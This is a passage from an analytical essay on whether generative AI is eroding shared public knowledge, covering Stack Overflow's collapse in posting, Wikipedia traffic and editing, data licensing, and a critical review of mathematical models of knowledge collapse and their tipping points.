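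$$\log P_{p,t} = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta D_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t},$$

where $P_{p,t}$ is the number of posts on site $p$ in week $t$. The term $\alpha_p$ stands for the site's usual level of activity and $\lambda_t$ for anything that affected all the sites in that week, such as a holiday. $D_{p,t}$ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{p,t}$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The number of interest is $\beta$, which measures how far Stack Overflow moved away from the other sites. It came out at −0.163, an average fall of $1 - e^{-0.163}$, or 15%.

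The effect grew as more people started using ChatGPT. By the end of April 2023, Stack Overflow had about 25% fewer posts than would be expected from trends on the comparison sites. This is less than the raw fall of a third because the estimate excludes any decline that the comparison sites shared.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. That is reasonable, but the estimate would be too high if something else reduced posting on Stack Overflow alone that winter. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* has the same weakness, and gives the example of a rival community appearing at the same time. It used a different method and found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks, which makes a fluke less likely.

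Answers seem to have fallen more than questions. The estimated average fall was 10% for questions and 15% for all posts, so answers must have dropped by more than 15%. Experienced users and experts also cut back more on answering than on asking. Sun proposes a test for sites with more questions than their contributors can handle. If questions fall but the chance of getting a reply holds steady, people may simply be asking chatbots instead. If both fall, contributors must be leaving as well. The Stack Overflow figures point towards the second case, but the estimate for questions is imprecise, and a fall in total answers doesn't necessarily lower the chance of getting a reply.

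Researchers could not make this kind of comparison for later years. Better models soon became available in Russia and China, and AI became good at mathematics, so the comparison sites could no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without AI. As a result, nobody has an equally careful estimate of how much of the 99% fall since 2022 is due to AI.

### The count in late 2026

Published counts for the same month often differ, even though most come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer. The Data Explorer counts only questions that still exist when the query is run, so the count for a month can change with the query date. PPC Land reported results from a query in early August 2026, while Cornelißen's data run to 24 October.

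| Month | Questions, August query | Questions, October query |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |

Deletions can explain why the count for July fell, but not why the counts for December and June rose. Moderators may have restored some questions, or the database may have changed in some other way. Month-to-month changes are therefore unreliable. PPC Land noted a 34% rise from June to July and asked whether the decline had stopped, but in the October data, July is 31% lower than June.

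The overall decline is far larger than these discrepancies. The October figure was 808 with a week left in the month, a pace that would give about 1,040 for the full month. Stack Overflow's archive has about 24 million questions, and doubling it at September's rate would take about 2,000 years.

### The decline before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was already shrinking when ChatGPT arrived. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and many former users blame strict moderation. Volunteers closed questions as duplicates, and beginners often faced hostility. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or marked down without explanation.

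The busiest month was in 2014, but the yearly total peaked in 2016 at 2.18 million questions and was still above two million in 2017. The total was 1.86 million in 2020, when the pandemic raised it, and 1.34 million in 2022.

The speed of the decline is the best evidence that moderation was not the main cause. Monthly questions fell by an average of 7% a year from March 2014 to November 2022, then by 71% a year until September 2026. At the earlier rate, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. Even at the 15% annual decline seen between 2020 and 2022, it would have received about 58,000.

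Moderation may still have made the site more vulnerable to losing users to chatbots. Programmers who expect a stranger to close their question will switch more readily than those who enjoy talking with other members. Developer communities on Reddit, which have stronger social ties, showed no detectable decline in the months after ChatGPT's release. If this explanation is right, the same AI product can drive most users away from one forum while having little effect on another.

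Conflict over AI also damaged the site. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025) examines the strike that moderators and contributors began in June 2023 over the company's policy on AI-generated content. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity gain, community strain*, report that some users also vandalised content in response to the company's AI plans. The strike began after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues analysed, so it can't explain the 25% fall they found, but it may have contributed to the later decline.

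### Whether the lost posts were valuable

Chatbots would do little damage to the supply of training data if they replaced only repetitive questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* presents research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li suggesting that repetitive questions are the ones being replaced. They analysed about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023 and counted a question as novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month.

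Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used votes to measure quality and found no fall in the share of badly rated posts, which suggests that chatbots were not mainly replacing bad questions. Relative to the comparison sites, posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, those by experts with more than 100 earlier posts by 15%, and those by users in between by about 22%. However, the other study of Stack Overflow from the same period found a sharp drop among new users, and nobody has resolved the disagreement.

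Both results can be right, because a clear question about a common Python error may get many votes without being novel, and an unusual combination of tags doesn't make a question useful. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found larger falls for popular languages such as Python and JavaScript, which ChatGPT's training data covered most.

Both studies stop in 2023, and Stack Overflow has received far fewer questions since then. Sharma and Li's figures imply roughly 43,000 novel questions a month before the increase they found. In September 2026, the site received 969 questions in total. Even if all of them were novel, the monthly number of novel questions had also fallen by about 98%.

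Some researchers told The European that the average quality of public data may improve if the remaining questions are more complex (*Complex questions still need people, not machines, researchers find*). But removing simple questions raises the average without adding any information, and developers could always have filtered them out. Simple questions were also useful because, as Sharma points out, they bring in traffic.

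The evidence on experts is mixed. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that less established contributors tended to leave first, but that departures sped up among those with high reputations (InfrastructureNews, *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar*, 2026). Ching's explanation is "signal compression", in which real experts get less recognition for their effort once a chatbot lets anyone produce an answer that looks expert.

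This is plausible, but the experts could equally have left because they had quarreled with the company or found too few interesting questions. Du and colleagues found that regulars stayed at nearly the same rate, which suggests that experts are not leaving every community faster, though their seven sites did not include Stack Overflow.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia depends less directly on its visitors, because editors can write articles without waiting for anyone to ask a question. Someone interested in medieval bridges may keep writing about them for a small audience. But traffic still matters over time because it brings in new volunteers and donations, as Data Leverage's *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* points out.

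Human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year, according to Wikimedia data cited by PPC Land. Total visits still rose, because crawler visits increased by more than human visits fell. Crawlers use Wikipedia's servers but don't correct errors or donate.

Evidence that people edit Wikipedia less is weaker. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared activity before and after ChatGPT's release in many languages. In most of them, the number of editors did not change by a statistically significant amount. It did in five, but ChatGPT was unavailable in three of those, so ChatGPT is an unlikely explanation.

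*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) made a sharper comparison between articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write on the subject and articles that don't. Among articles no more than six months old, views and edits of the similar ones hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, while those of the dissimilar ones rose. ChatGPT may therefore have prevented growth in the similar articles, but something unrelated could also have raised interest in the dissimilar ones. Either way, the similar articles only fell behind the others, whereas activity on Stack Overflow collapsed.

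If most editors joined years ago and keep their habits, a shortage of new readers would take time to reduce the number of editors. The figures so far are consistent with such a delay.

### Private conversations

Much of what people used to post publicly is now in private chat logs, which the AI company's competitors cannot see. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this favours whichever company takes an early lead. More users give it more conversations to learn from, which help it improve its product and attract still more users, while the public data its competitors need becomes scarcer.

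The same shift may be happening on GitHub, where programmers store code and work on it together. *Coding Alone?* followed the same people over time and found that their output had become less closely linked to their participation in public reviews, comments and discussions. Programmers can therefore write plenty of code while leaving less public record of their reasoning. The study did not measure what people asked an AI, so it does not prove that AI caused the change.

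### Blocked and licensed archives

Website owners can also block crawlers from material that people have already published. If a site blocks Common Crawl in its robots.txt file, its pages stop appearing in new versions of the archive, although people can still read them in a browser. This hurts small developers and researchers most, because a large company can negotiate with the site directly.

Owners can restrict access to their data without closing it off completely. The Wikimedia Foundation slows down some scrapers and charges companies such as Google and Meta, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). Reddit sells access to its data and sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had trained on the data without permission. PPC Land reports that Reddit's executives have discussed whether to keep supplying Google, which now sends the site fewer visitors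 in return.

Data licensing is still a small source of revenue for Reddit. In one quarter, the company earned $36 million from data licences and $549 million from advertising, so licences made up about 6% of the two combined. Reddit has also claimed that its content accounted for about a third of one major model's training set, but it has an interest in a high figure because it sells the data.

Stack Overflow signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, as Futurism's *Stack Underflow* notes, and advertises "decades of verified, technical knowledge" to AI developers. But it has less to sell than Reddit. Its old posts carry Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them under certain conditions, so buyers are probably paying mainly for convenient access. It also gets only about a thousand new questions a month, so its new posts are worth little.

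### Missing data and closed data

An outside developer gets no new text from either a blocked forum or an abandoned one, so the two look much the same. But the difference affects whether the loss can be undone.

| What happens | Does a record exist? | Who could train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer solves a problem with a chatbot | Usually, in a private log | The chatbot's operator, if the user's settings allow it |
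| A forum turns crawlers away | Yes | The forum's owner and anyone it lets in |
| A site sells access to its archive | Yes | Its customers |
| An expert never sees a question and never explains the answer | No | Nobody |
| A newcomer leaves before becoming an expert | No | Nobody |

Explanations that no one wrote are harder to obtain later than material in a closed archive. The archive's owner can reopen it, perhaps in return for payment, and all the old material becomes available at once. Someone could write a missing explanation later, but only if the problem still matters and somebody remembers the solution.

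When someone asks an AI instead of posting on Stack Overflow, other people can lose both the answer and later corrections to it. A stranger who finds a Stack Overflow answer two years later might add that it stopped working in version 3. A chat log preserves the original exchange, but no stranger reads it, so nobody adds the correction.

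## Mathematical models in which shared knowledge collapses

Counts of posts and editors cannot show whether one loss causes enough further losses to create a tipping point, so several teams have built mathematical models of the process. The models show which assumptions lead to a lasting collapse, but hardly any models have been tested on data.

### Learning that also helps other people

The most detailed model is from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by MIT researchers Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026). They assume that good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as how soon an investor will need the money, concerns one person's situation.

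When people learn, they gain knowledge about their own situation and also add to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants a working system. Writing up the solution in public helps many others but brings the programmer little benefit. People therefore decide how much to learn based on their own situation, and general knowledge grows as a by-product. The AI in the model gives accurate advice about each person's situation, which removes much of their reason to learn, so they also produce less general knowledge.

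The stock of general knowledge, $X$, is a precision, meaning one divided by the variance of the community's best estimate. In each period, $I$ people each make an effort $e_t$, and the stock changes as follows:

$$X_{t+1} = \left[\frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t} + \Sigma^2\right]^{-1}.$$

The constant $\lambda_G$ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how much the world changes between periods. Suppose $\Sigma^2$ is 0.25, the stock is 2 and people's effort adds another 2. The stock, which is measured as a precision, rises to 4, so the variance is 0.25. Change in the world then raises the variance to 0.5, which brings the stock back to 2. Without any effort, the stock would have fallen to 1.33.

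A decision succeeds fully only if the person's estimates of the general facts and of their own situation are both close enough to the truth. For an estimate with precision $Y$, the chance of this is $G(Y) = 2\Phi(\sqrt{Y}) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person's precision about their own situation is

$$Y_t = \sigma^{-2} + \lambda_I e_t + \tau_A,$$

which adds up what they would know anyway, what they learn through effort and the accuracy of the AI's advice, $\tau_A$. In the simplest version of the model, people choose the effort that maximises $G(X_t)\,G(Y_t) - e_t^{\alpha}/\alpha$, where the last term is the cost of effort. The solution is

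$$e_t^{\alpha-1} = \lambda_I\, G(X_t)\, g(Y_t),$$

where $g$ is the slope of $G$. The right-hand side is the reward for a little more effort. It rises with the stock, because knowing your own situation is more useful if you also understand the subject. It falls as the AI gets more accurate, because improving an estimate matters less when it is already good. For example, someone whose precision is 0.5 without AI has a 52% chance of judging their own situation well enough. An AI with an accuracy of 0.5 raises this to 68%, but cuts the reward for extra effort by 45%.

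How strongly people react depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha-1)$. A 45% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 70% if the elasticity is 2, by 91% if it is 4 and by 99.7% if it is 10.

### When the model has two stable states

Knowledge can collapse for good if this elasticity is above 4, but not if it is below 4. When the stock is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to $X^2$, while the effort people choose is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, the effort people choose shrinks faster than the effort needed, so a small stock dwindles to nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is below 4, even a tiny stock grows back. In that case, a better AI still lowers the level at which the stock settles, but this decline has no threshold and reverses if the AI is removed.

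As an invented example of what happens when the elasticity is above 4, suppose there are a million people, the elasticity is 10, the precision without AI or effort is 0.5, $\Sigma^2$ is 0.25 and the remaining constants are 1.

| AI accuracy $\tau_A$ | Stock below which knowledge dies out | Stock in the good state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 3.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 3.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.85 |
| 0.25 | Any stock | None |

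As the AI improves, the threshold rises, so more starting points lead to collapse. The good state shrinks slowly at first, then disappears when the AI's accuracy passes about 0.246. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for elasticities above 4, except that in some cases the good state doesn't exist even without AI.

The model also has hysteresis. If the AI's accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and later returns to 0.20, the community recovers only if its stock is still above 0.87.

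The elasticity is therefore the most important number in the argument, but the paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate it. An elasticity of 4 is already a very strong response, since halving the reward would cut effort by 94%. Acemoglu and colleagues note that medical training requirements make effort less elastic by setting a minimum level of learning. The critical value is higher if a little effort produces much of the public by-product. For example, it is 8 if the by-product grows with the square root of effort.

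Larger communities can tolerate more accurate AI before the good state disappears, but in very large communities this accuracy limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge. AI might also help people share what they learn. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this prevents the decline only if sharing improves quickly enough as AI becomes more accurate. With an elasticity of 10, each 0.1 increase in accuracy would have to make the sharing community effectively about 65% larger.

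### A pause followed by a cap

People in the model benefit from moderately accurate AI. In the example, their chance of getting both estimates right is 50% without AI and peaks at 54% when the AI's accuracy is about 0.18. If the accuracy exceeds 0.246, that chance eventually falls to zero, because in the model, advice about people's own situations is useless to them if they know nothing about the subject.

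Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who can make the AI less accurate by adding random noise to its advice. In the best policy they find, the regulator first suspends the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and the stock of shared knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows the AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that is best for people in the long run.

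The pause works only if the stock is still above the threshold that applies without AI. Suppose an AI with an accuracy of 0.5 arrives in the example community. The stock falls from 3.91 to 2.08 in one period and drops below the threshold of 0.24 after about 17 periods. The stock recovers if the pause starts before that point, but not if it starts later.

MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the two-phase policy as generally necessary. But in the paper it summarizes, a community with a large enough stock of knowledge can skip the pause, and an AI less accurate than the best level needs no cap. The paper also compares policies by their average benefit over an infinite future, so any harm during a pause doesn't affect the result, however long the pause lasts. A real government would have to weigh years of worse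 medical or financial advice against a collapse that might never happen.

### Knowledge from other sources

In the basic model, new general knowledge comes only from people who are trying to solve their own problems. Acemoglu and colleagues also examine what happens if synthetic data adds a fixed amount, $\tau_{syn}$, in every period:

$$X_{t+1} = \left[\frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t + \tau_{syn}} + \Sigma^2\right]^{-1}.$$

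In areas such as games and formal proofs, an automatic check can confirm that a machine has found something new. When such checks are possible, the model's stock of knowledge can no longer fall to zero. A low state may remain, but it keeps some knowledge, and more synthetic data raises that amount. Making AI advice more accurate still reduces knowledge in both the low state and the high one.

Even a modest amount of such data can make the collapse reversible. If synthetic data adds 0.1 per period in the example, the stock settles at 0.58 even when nobody makes any effort. That is above the no-AI threshold of 0.24, so the community would recover if the AI's advice were withdrawn.

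Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that people could play the same role as synthetic data. Everyone in the model is identical and learns only for private benefit. Real communities also include people whose main activity is passing on knowledge, and AI advice does not remove their reason to contribute. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who helped keep younger relatives alive during human evolution, and argues that if the model included even a small number of them, zero knowledge would no longer be a stable state.

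The example supports this. Suppose 100 of the million people keep up the effort that everyone makes in the good state, and the rest stop learning. The stock settles at about 0.25, just high enough to recover once the AI is gone. With an AI of accuracy 0.20 still in use, however, the community would stay stuck at a low level. Robbins's remedy also has a long-term weakness, because future experts have to come from current learners. If newcomers leave before they become experts, as they increasingly did on the code-heavy Stack Exchange sites, the supply of experts could run out.

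Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, accepts the mechanism but thinks the model understates the danger. Fetzer argues that markets reward the wrong kind of knowledge, because companies can sell predictions about individuals, while checking claims and adding to common knowledge pays badly. Fetzer wants universities, public agencies and other institutions to reward verification. The commentary proposes a possible cause but offers no measurements of how strong it is.

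The model also assumes that the AI's accuracy, $\tau_A$, stays the same however little general knowledge remains, and this assumption matters more for the supply of training data. Acemoglu and colleagues say that AI depends on human knowledge, but they leave this dependence out of their equations. If the AI got worse as general knowledge shrank, people would have more reason to learn again, and this feedback might stop the collapse. The model therefore describes how people could lose shared knowledge while their AI keeps working well, but it doesn't show that AI would run out of useful data.

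### A forum that competes with an AI

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, model how an AI and a forum compete for users. Braess's paradox is that adding a road to a network can slow traffic for everyone. Similarly, in their model, adding an AI can leave everyone worse off, even though it gives better answers than the forum at first.

The AI's usefulness, $R^c$, falls with the time since its last training, because its knowledge becomes outdated. The forum's usefulness, $R^s$, falls as the share of people using the AI, $p$, rises, because a forum needs people to answer questions. In each round, people choose according to how useful both services were in the previous round:

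$$p_{t+1} = \frac{e^{\beta R^c_t}}{e^{\beta R^c_t} + e^{\beta R^s_t}}.$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more consistently people choose the better service. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's main example, $\beta$ is 1, a newly trained AI is worth 3 and its value halves every round. The forum is worth $1-p$, so it would give everyone 1 per round if there were no AI. Everyone starts with the AI, and its owner never trains it again. Their equations then give these values:

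| Round | Share using the AI | Average benefit | Total benefit so far | Total with only the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.43 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.37 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.37 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.40 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.43 | 12.2 | 20 |

Users are ahead until round 6 and behind from round 7. But this example has no tipping point. About a third of people keep choosing the AI after it has become nearly worthless, but only because the rule makes their choices partly random. If the AI disappeared, everyone would return to the forum and it would be as useful as before.

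A company maximising its revenue wouldn't behave like this either. It would train the AI in seven of the 20 rounds, and users would be better off than with the forum alone.

Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases even the most profitable training schedule harms users. This can happen when people always pick the service that was better in the previous round. Once everyone uses the AI, the forum is empty and worth nothing, so even a badly outdated AI is better. The owner keeps all its customers without paying for more training. With the values from the example, the total benefit to users never reaches 6, while the forum would have provided 20 over 20 rounds. Users would gain from returning to the forum, but only if they returned together.

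In another of their examples, the outcome depends on how many people start with the AI. The forum works well until about 80% of people have left, then quickly becomes useless. If at most 70% of people start with the AI, nearly everyone ends up on the forum, and if at least 80% do, nearly everyone ends up with the AI. Without further training, the second outcome is temporary, because their equations imply that people return to the forum after about 12 rounds. If the owner trains the AI in every round, however, there are two stable states. Either about 73% of people use the AI and the forum still works, or almost everyone uses the AI and the forum is worthless.

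Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest that a regulator could limit the time between training rounds. This would work in their model because training always restores the AI's full value, even if nobody has posted on the forum for years. In reality, an abandoned forum would provide no new training data. The model explains how people can get stuck with a poor service, but leaves out how their departure from the forum affects the AI's training data.

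### A game with three strategies

That effect is central to the model in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026). Pairs of people work on a joint product, such as a report, and each person can do the work, leave it to an AI or do nothing. People copy the strategies that earn others the most.

Human work costs the person who does it $c_h$ and adds $b/2$ to the benefit of each partner. Using AI costs less, $c_a$, and adds $a/2$ for each partner. The AI starts out as good as a person but gets worse as more people use it:

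$$a = b - m\,x_{AI},$$

where $x_{AI}$ is the share of people using AI and $m$ is the strength of model collapse.

If $b$ is more than $2c_h$, people would do the work even without AI. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with $b = 4.5$, $c_h = 2$, $c_a = 1.5$ and $m = 2$. Without AI, everyone works and gets 2.5. The first person to use AI gets 3, because the work is just as good and $c_a$ is lower than $c_h$, so others follow. As they do, the AI's contribution gets worse, until half of the people use it and $a$ has fallen to 3.5. Then nobody gains by switching, and everyone gets 2.25, which is 10% less than without AI.

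The loss arises because AI users ignore the harm to their partners. At the end of this process, an AI user saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 from the lower quality, so using AI leaves them no better or worse off. But their partner also loses 0.5 and saves nothing. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers the average benefit if people would have done the work without it and some still do it by hand at the end.

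In these cases, stronger model collapse does less harm because it discourages people from using AI. The loss in the example is 0.5 at $m = 1$, 0.25 at $m = 2$ and 0.05 at $m = 10$. When $m$ is below 1, everyone uses AI, with a net gain if $m$ is below 0.5. People also gain when AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done. With $b = 3.5$ and $m = 2$, nobody would work if AI were unavailable, and having it raises the average benefit from 0 to 0.375.

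Habit can make a small loss from AI use much larger. Baumann and colleagues consider people who divide their time between valuable work and routine tasks that they would skip if those tasks were all they had to do. If people must use the same strategy for both, the benefits of AI for routine tasks lead them to use it for valuable work too. With the paper's parameter values, AI lowers the average benefit by 6% when people do only valuable work, but by nearly half when routine tasks take up 56% of their time. The effect is weaker if people can switch strategies for a small penalty.

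This game has no tipping point, since each set of values leads to only one stable state. The AI's quality depends only on how many people use it now, so it recovers as soon as they stop, whereas a real model trained on poor data would stay poor until its developer retrained it. Baumann and colleagues don't estimate $m$ for any real task. Experiments in which developers kept human data and filtered AI output suggest that $m$ could be small, in which case AI could make people better off.

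### Five quantities that affect one another

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, cover more of the loop than the other models. They track the size of a shared archive ($K$), its average quality ($q$), the AI's skill ($\theta$), people's skill ($H$) and the number of questions people ask the AI ($Q$). The archive changes according to

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \alpha_H H + \alpha_A Q\, g(a) - \delta_K K,$$

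$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_H H}{K}(q_H - q) + \frac{\alpha_A Q\, g(a)}{K}(a - q) - \delta_q q.$$

The coefficients $\alpha_H$ and $\alpha_A$ set how much people and AI add to the archive. Human contributions pull its quality towards $q_H$, and AI contributions pull it towards $a$, the accuracy of the AI's answers. The two $\delta$ terms stand for material that disappears or goes out of date.

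The function $g(a)$ represents an admission gate, such as moderation or peer review, that lets in more of the AI's output when its answers are more accurate. With the settings used in most of the scenarios, a lenient gate admits 73% of the output from an AI with an accuracy of 0.6, and a strict gate admits 12%.

The other three equations complete the loop. The AI learns from the archive and from its users' feedback, people learn from both the archive and the AI, and less skilled people ask the AI more questions. Nettasinghe and Zhao simulated nine scenarios, including these five:

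| Scenario | Human inflow $\alpha_H$ | AI inflow $\alpha_A$ | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy growth | 0.50 | 0.05 | Lenient | The archive and people's skill grow |
| Healthy growth, strict gate | 0.50 | 0.05 | Strict | Higher quality but a smaller archive |
| Worst case | 0.05 | 0.50 | Lenient | Quality, people's skill and the AI's skill all fall |
| Gate-keeping | 0.25 | 0.30 | Strict | Quality levels off and skills improve |
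| Strong user feedback | 0.05 | 0.50 | Lenient | The AI's skill rises while quality falls |

In the worst case, AI adds most of the new material and people learn more readily from AI than from the archive. Poor answers lower the archive's quality, which makes both the AI and people less skilled. People then ask more questions, and the extra answers lower the quality further.

Nettasinghe and Zhao present the gate-keeping scenario as evidence that a strict gate prevents this collapse. But that scenario also has five times the human inflow and 40% less AI inflow than the worst case, so the gate may not be the only reason the archive avoids collapse. The two healthy-growth scenarios are a fairer test because they differ only in the gate. They show that a strict gate improves quality, but not that it can prevent collapse in the worst case.

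The scenario with strong user feedback suggests that an AI could keep improving while the public archive gets worse. However, the accuracy of the AI's answers equals its skill, converted to a score between 0 and 1, times the archive's quality. Raising the AI's skill from its starting value to the maximum increases the skill score by about 27%, and a 22% fall in the archive's quality would cancel out that gain.

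The chosen values also make AI text harmful in every scenario that includes it. The AI's answers can never be more than 73% as good as the archive, however skilled it becomes, so adding them always lowers the average. These values therefore rule out an AI that corrects an archive's mistakes or contributes a new proof.

Nettasinghe and Zhao say that their simulations can identify tipping points. All nine scenarios start from the same values and differ only in their settings, so they show that the results depend on the settings, but not whether the same settings allow two stable states or whether there is hysteresis.

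The paper also applies the model to medical research and open-source software, using published statistics. The medical archive ends up with higher quality, and the software archive grows larger. The comparison is shaky because the paper derives human inflow from the archive's growth rate for medicine, but from contributions per developer for software.

### The fit to Wikipedia

Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted the equation for archive size to English Wikipedia, using the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They measured the archive's growth by new pages and human skill by the number of active editors. The human coefficient, $\alpha_H$, fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the AI coefficient, $\alpha_A$, rose from almost zero to 0.96. They interpret this as AI partly replacing human contributions.

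The fall in the editor coefficient from 0.70 to 0.22 means that the fitted equation attributes fewer new pages to each active editor, not that editors wrote two thirds less. The researchers had no count of AI-written pages, so they used Wikipedia's page views to represent demand for AI. Page views are a poor substitute because chatbot use was growing while Wikipedia was losing human visitors. The AI coefficient therefore shows how closely new pages followed page views, and many things besides AI could have changed that relationship.

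The result held when Nettasinghe and Zhao changed some of the fixed values or used the previous month's page views, but these checks don't solve the problem with page views. The researchers call the fit a proof of concept, not a causal test. It also covers only one of the five equations, so it provides no evidence that the whole loop works as they describe.

### A claimed threshold that the equations lack

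A smaller model shows why it is worth checking the equations behind a claimed tipping point. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe human ability $H$, data quality $Q$ and AI capability $M$. People rely on AI to a degree $u$, between 0 and 1. After substituting the paper's formulas for AI-written data and leaving out the terms for outside help, the equations are

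$$\frac{dH}{dt} = a(1-u) - buH, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = cH - d\alpha uM, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = eQ - f\beta\alpha uM,$$

where the other letters are positive constants.

The paper claims that a healthy state becomes unstable when $u$ passes a critical value and that the system then moves to a degraded one. But when $u$ is fixed, these equations are linear, and for any $u$ above zero they have exactly one steady state, which is always stable. In the paper's own simulation, all three quantities decline smoothly as people rely more on AI, and the "critical" value is just where the curve for data quality bends most. A gradual decline could still be harmful, but reducing $u$ would reverse it. The paper includes no data and describes the model as conceptual.

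### How quickly an AI should learn from people

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, found a threshold in the speed at which an AI updates. In their model, people start with independent estimates of some fact and then repeatedly adjust them towards those of the people they listen to. An AI also gives everyone a weighted average of people's opinions. If $m_t$ is the current weighted average and $a_t$ is what the AI tells people, then

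$$a_{t+1} = \rho\, a_t + (1-\rho)\, m_t.$$

A low $\rho$ means the AI updates quickly. People's opinions always converge on a single answer, which is judged by its distance from the average of the original estimates, the best answer available.

Suppose ten people estimate the cost of a bridge, and everyone gives one influential person's opinion half of the total weight. Without AI, that person's estimate determines 50% of the group's final answer, when the ideal would be 10%. Suppose an AI then gives all ten people equal weight, and people base 20% of each new opinion on what it tells them. If the AI updates slowly ($\rho = 0.9$), the influential person's share falls to 23%. If it updates quickly ($\rho = 0.1$), the share falls only to 43%, because the AI soon learns opinions that the influential person has already shaped and preserves less of the original estimates.

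Nobody knows exactly who listens to whom or how much people rely on AI, so Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues looked for ways to weight people's opinions that would improve the final answer across a range of possible communities. If the AI updates slowly enough, such weightings exist and leave some room for error. Above a critical speed, no range of weightings works reliably. Separate AI systems that each learn from a local group or about a single topic avoid this problem. Replacing them with one global system makes the answer worse on at least one topic.

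This seems to conflict with Taitler and Ben-Porat's proposal to make companies retrain more often, but the two models make opposite assumptions about new information. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that the world keeps changing and each training round brings the AI up to date. In the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, people receive independent information only once, at the start, so an AI that updates quickly mostly learns from opinions it has already influenced. A real AI has to keep up with a changing world and also learns from people it has influenced. Frequent training makes sense when people are reporting new facts, such as bugs in recent software, and is riskier when they are mostly repeating the AI's earlier answers.

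The critical speed is the threshold that determines whether a developer can find a reliable design. It is not a tipping point, because the community still has only one final state. Only two of the six models below clearly allow two stable states under the same conditions, and nobody has tested either on data.

| Model | What has a threshold | Can two stable states coexist? | Tested on data? |
|---|---|---|---|
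| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | The stock of general knowledge, and the AI accuracy at which the good state disappears | Yes, if the elasticity of effort is above 4 and the AI is not too accurate | No |
| Taitler and Ben-Porat | The share of people who use the AI instead of the forum | Yes, for some values | No |
| Baumann and colleagues | Nothing that tips, although the mix of strategies depends on the strength of model collapse | No | No |
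| Nettasinghe and Zhao | Possibly archive quality and skills, which collapse under some settings | Not shown | Only the equation for archive size, on Wikipedia |
| Wu, Kang and colleagues | Nothing, despite the claim | No | No |
| Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues | The updating speed above which no range of weightings is reliable | No | No |

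## Whether AI progress still depends on new public data

Even if a forum can collapse permanently, as in two of these models, AI might keep improving without it. The period since Vincent and colleagues published their argument in February 2025 offers a first test. Cornelißen counted 95% fewer monthly questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026 than in December 2024, but AI improved faster during that period than before it.

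### The record since February 2025

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, into a single capabilities index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best model available in February 2025, OpenAI's o1, scored 142.7. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, so the best score rose in 16 months by about as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

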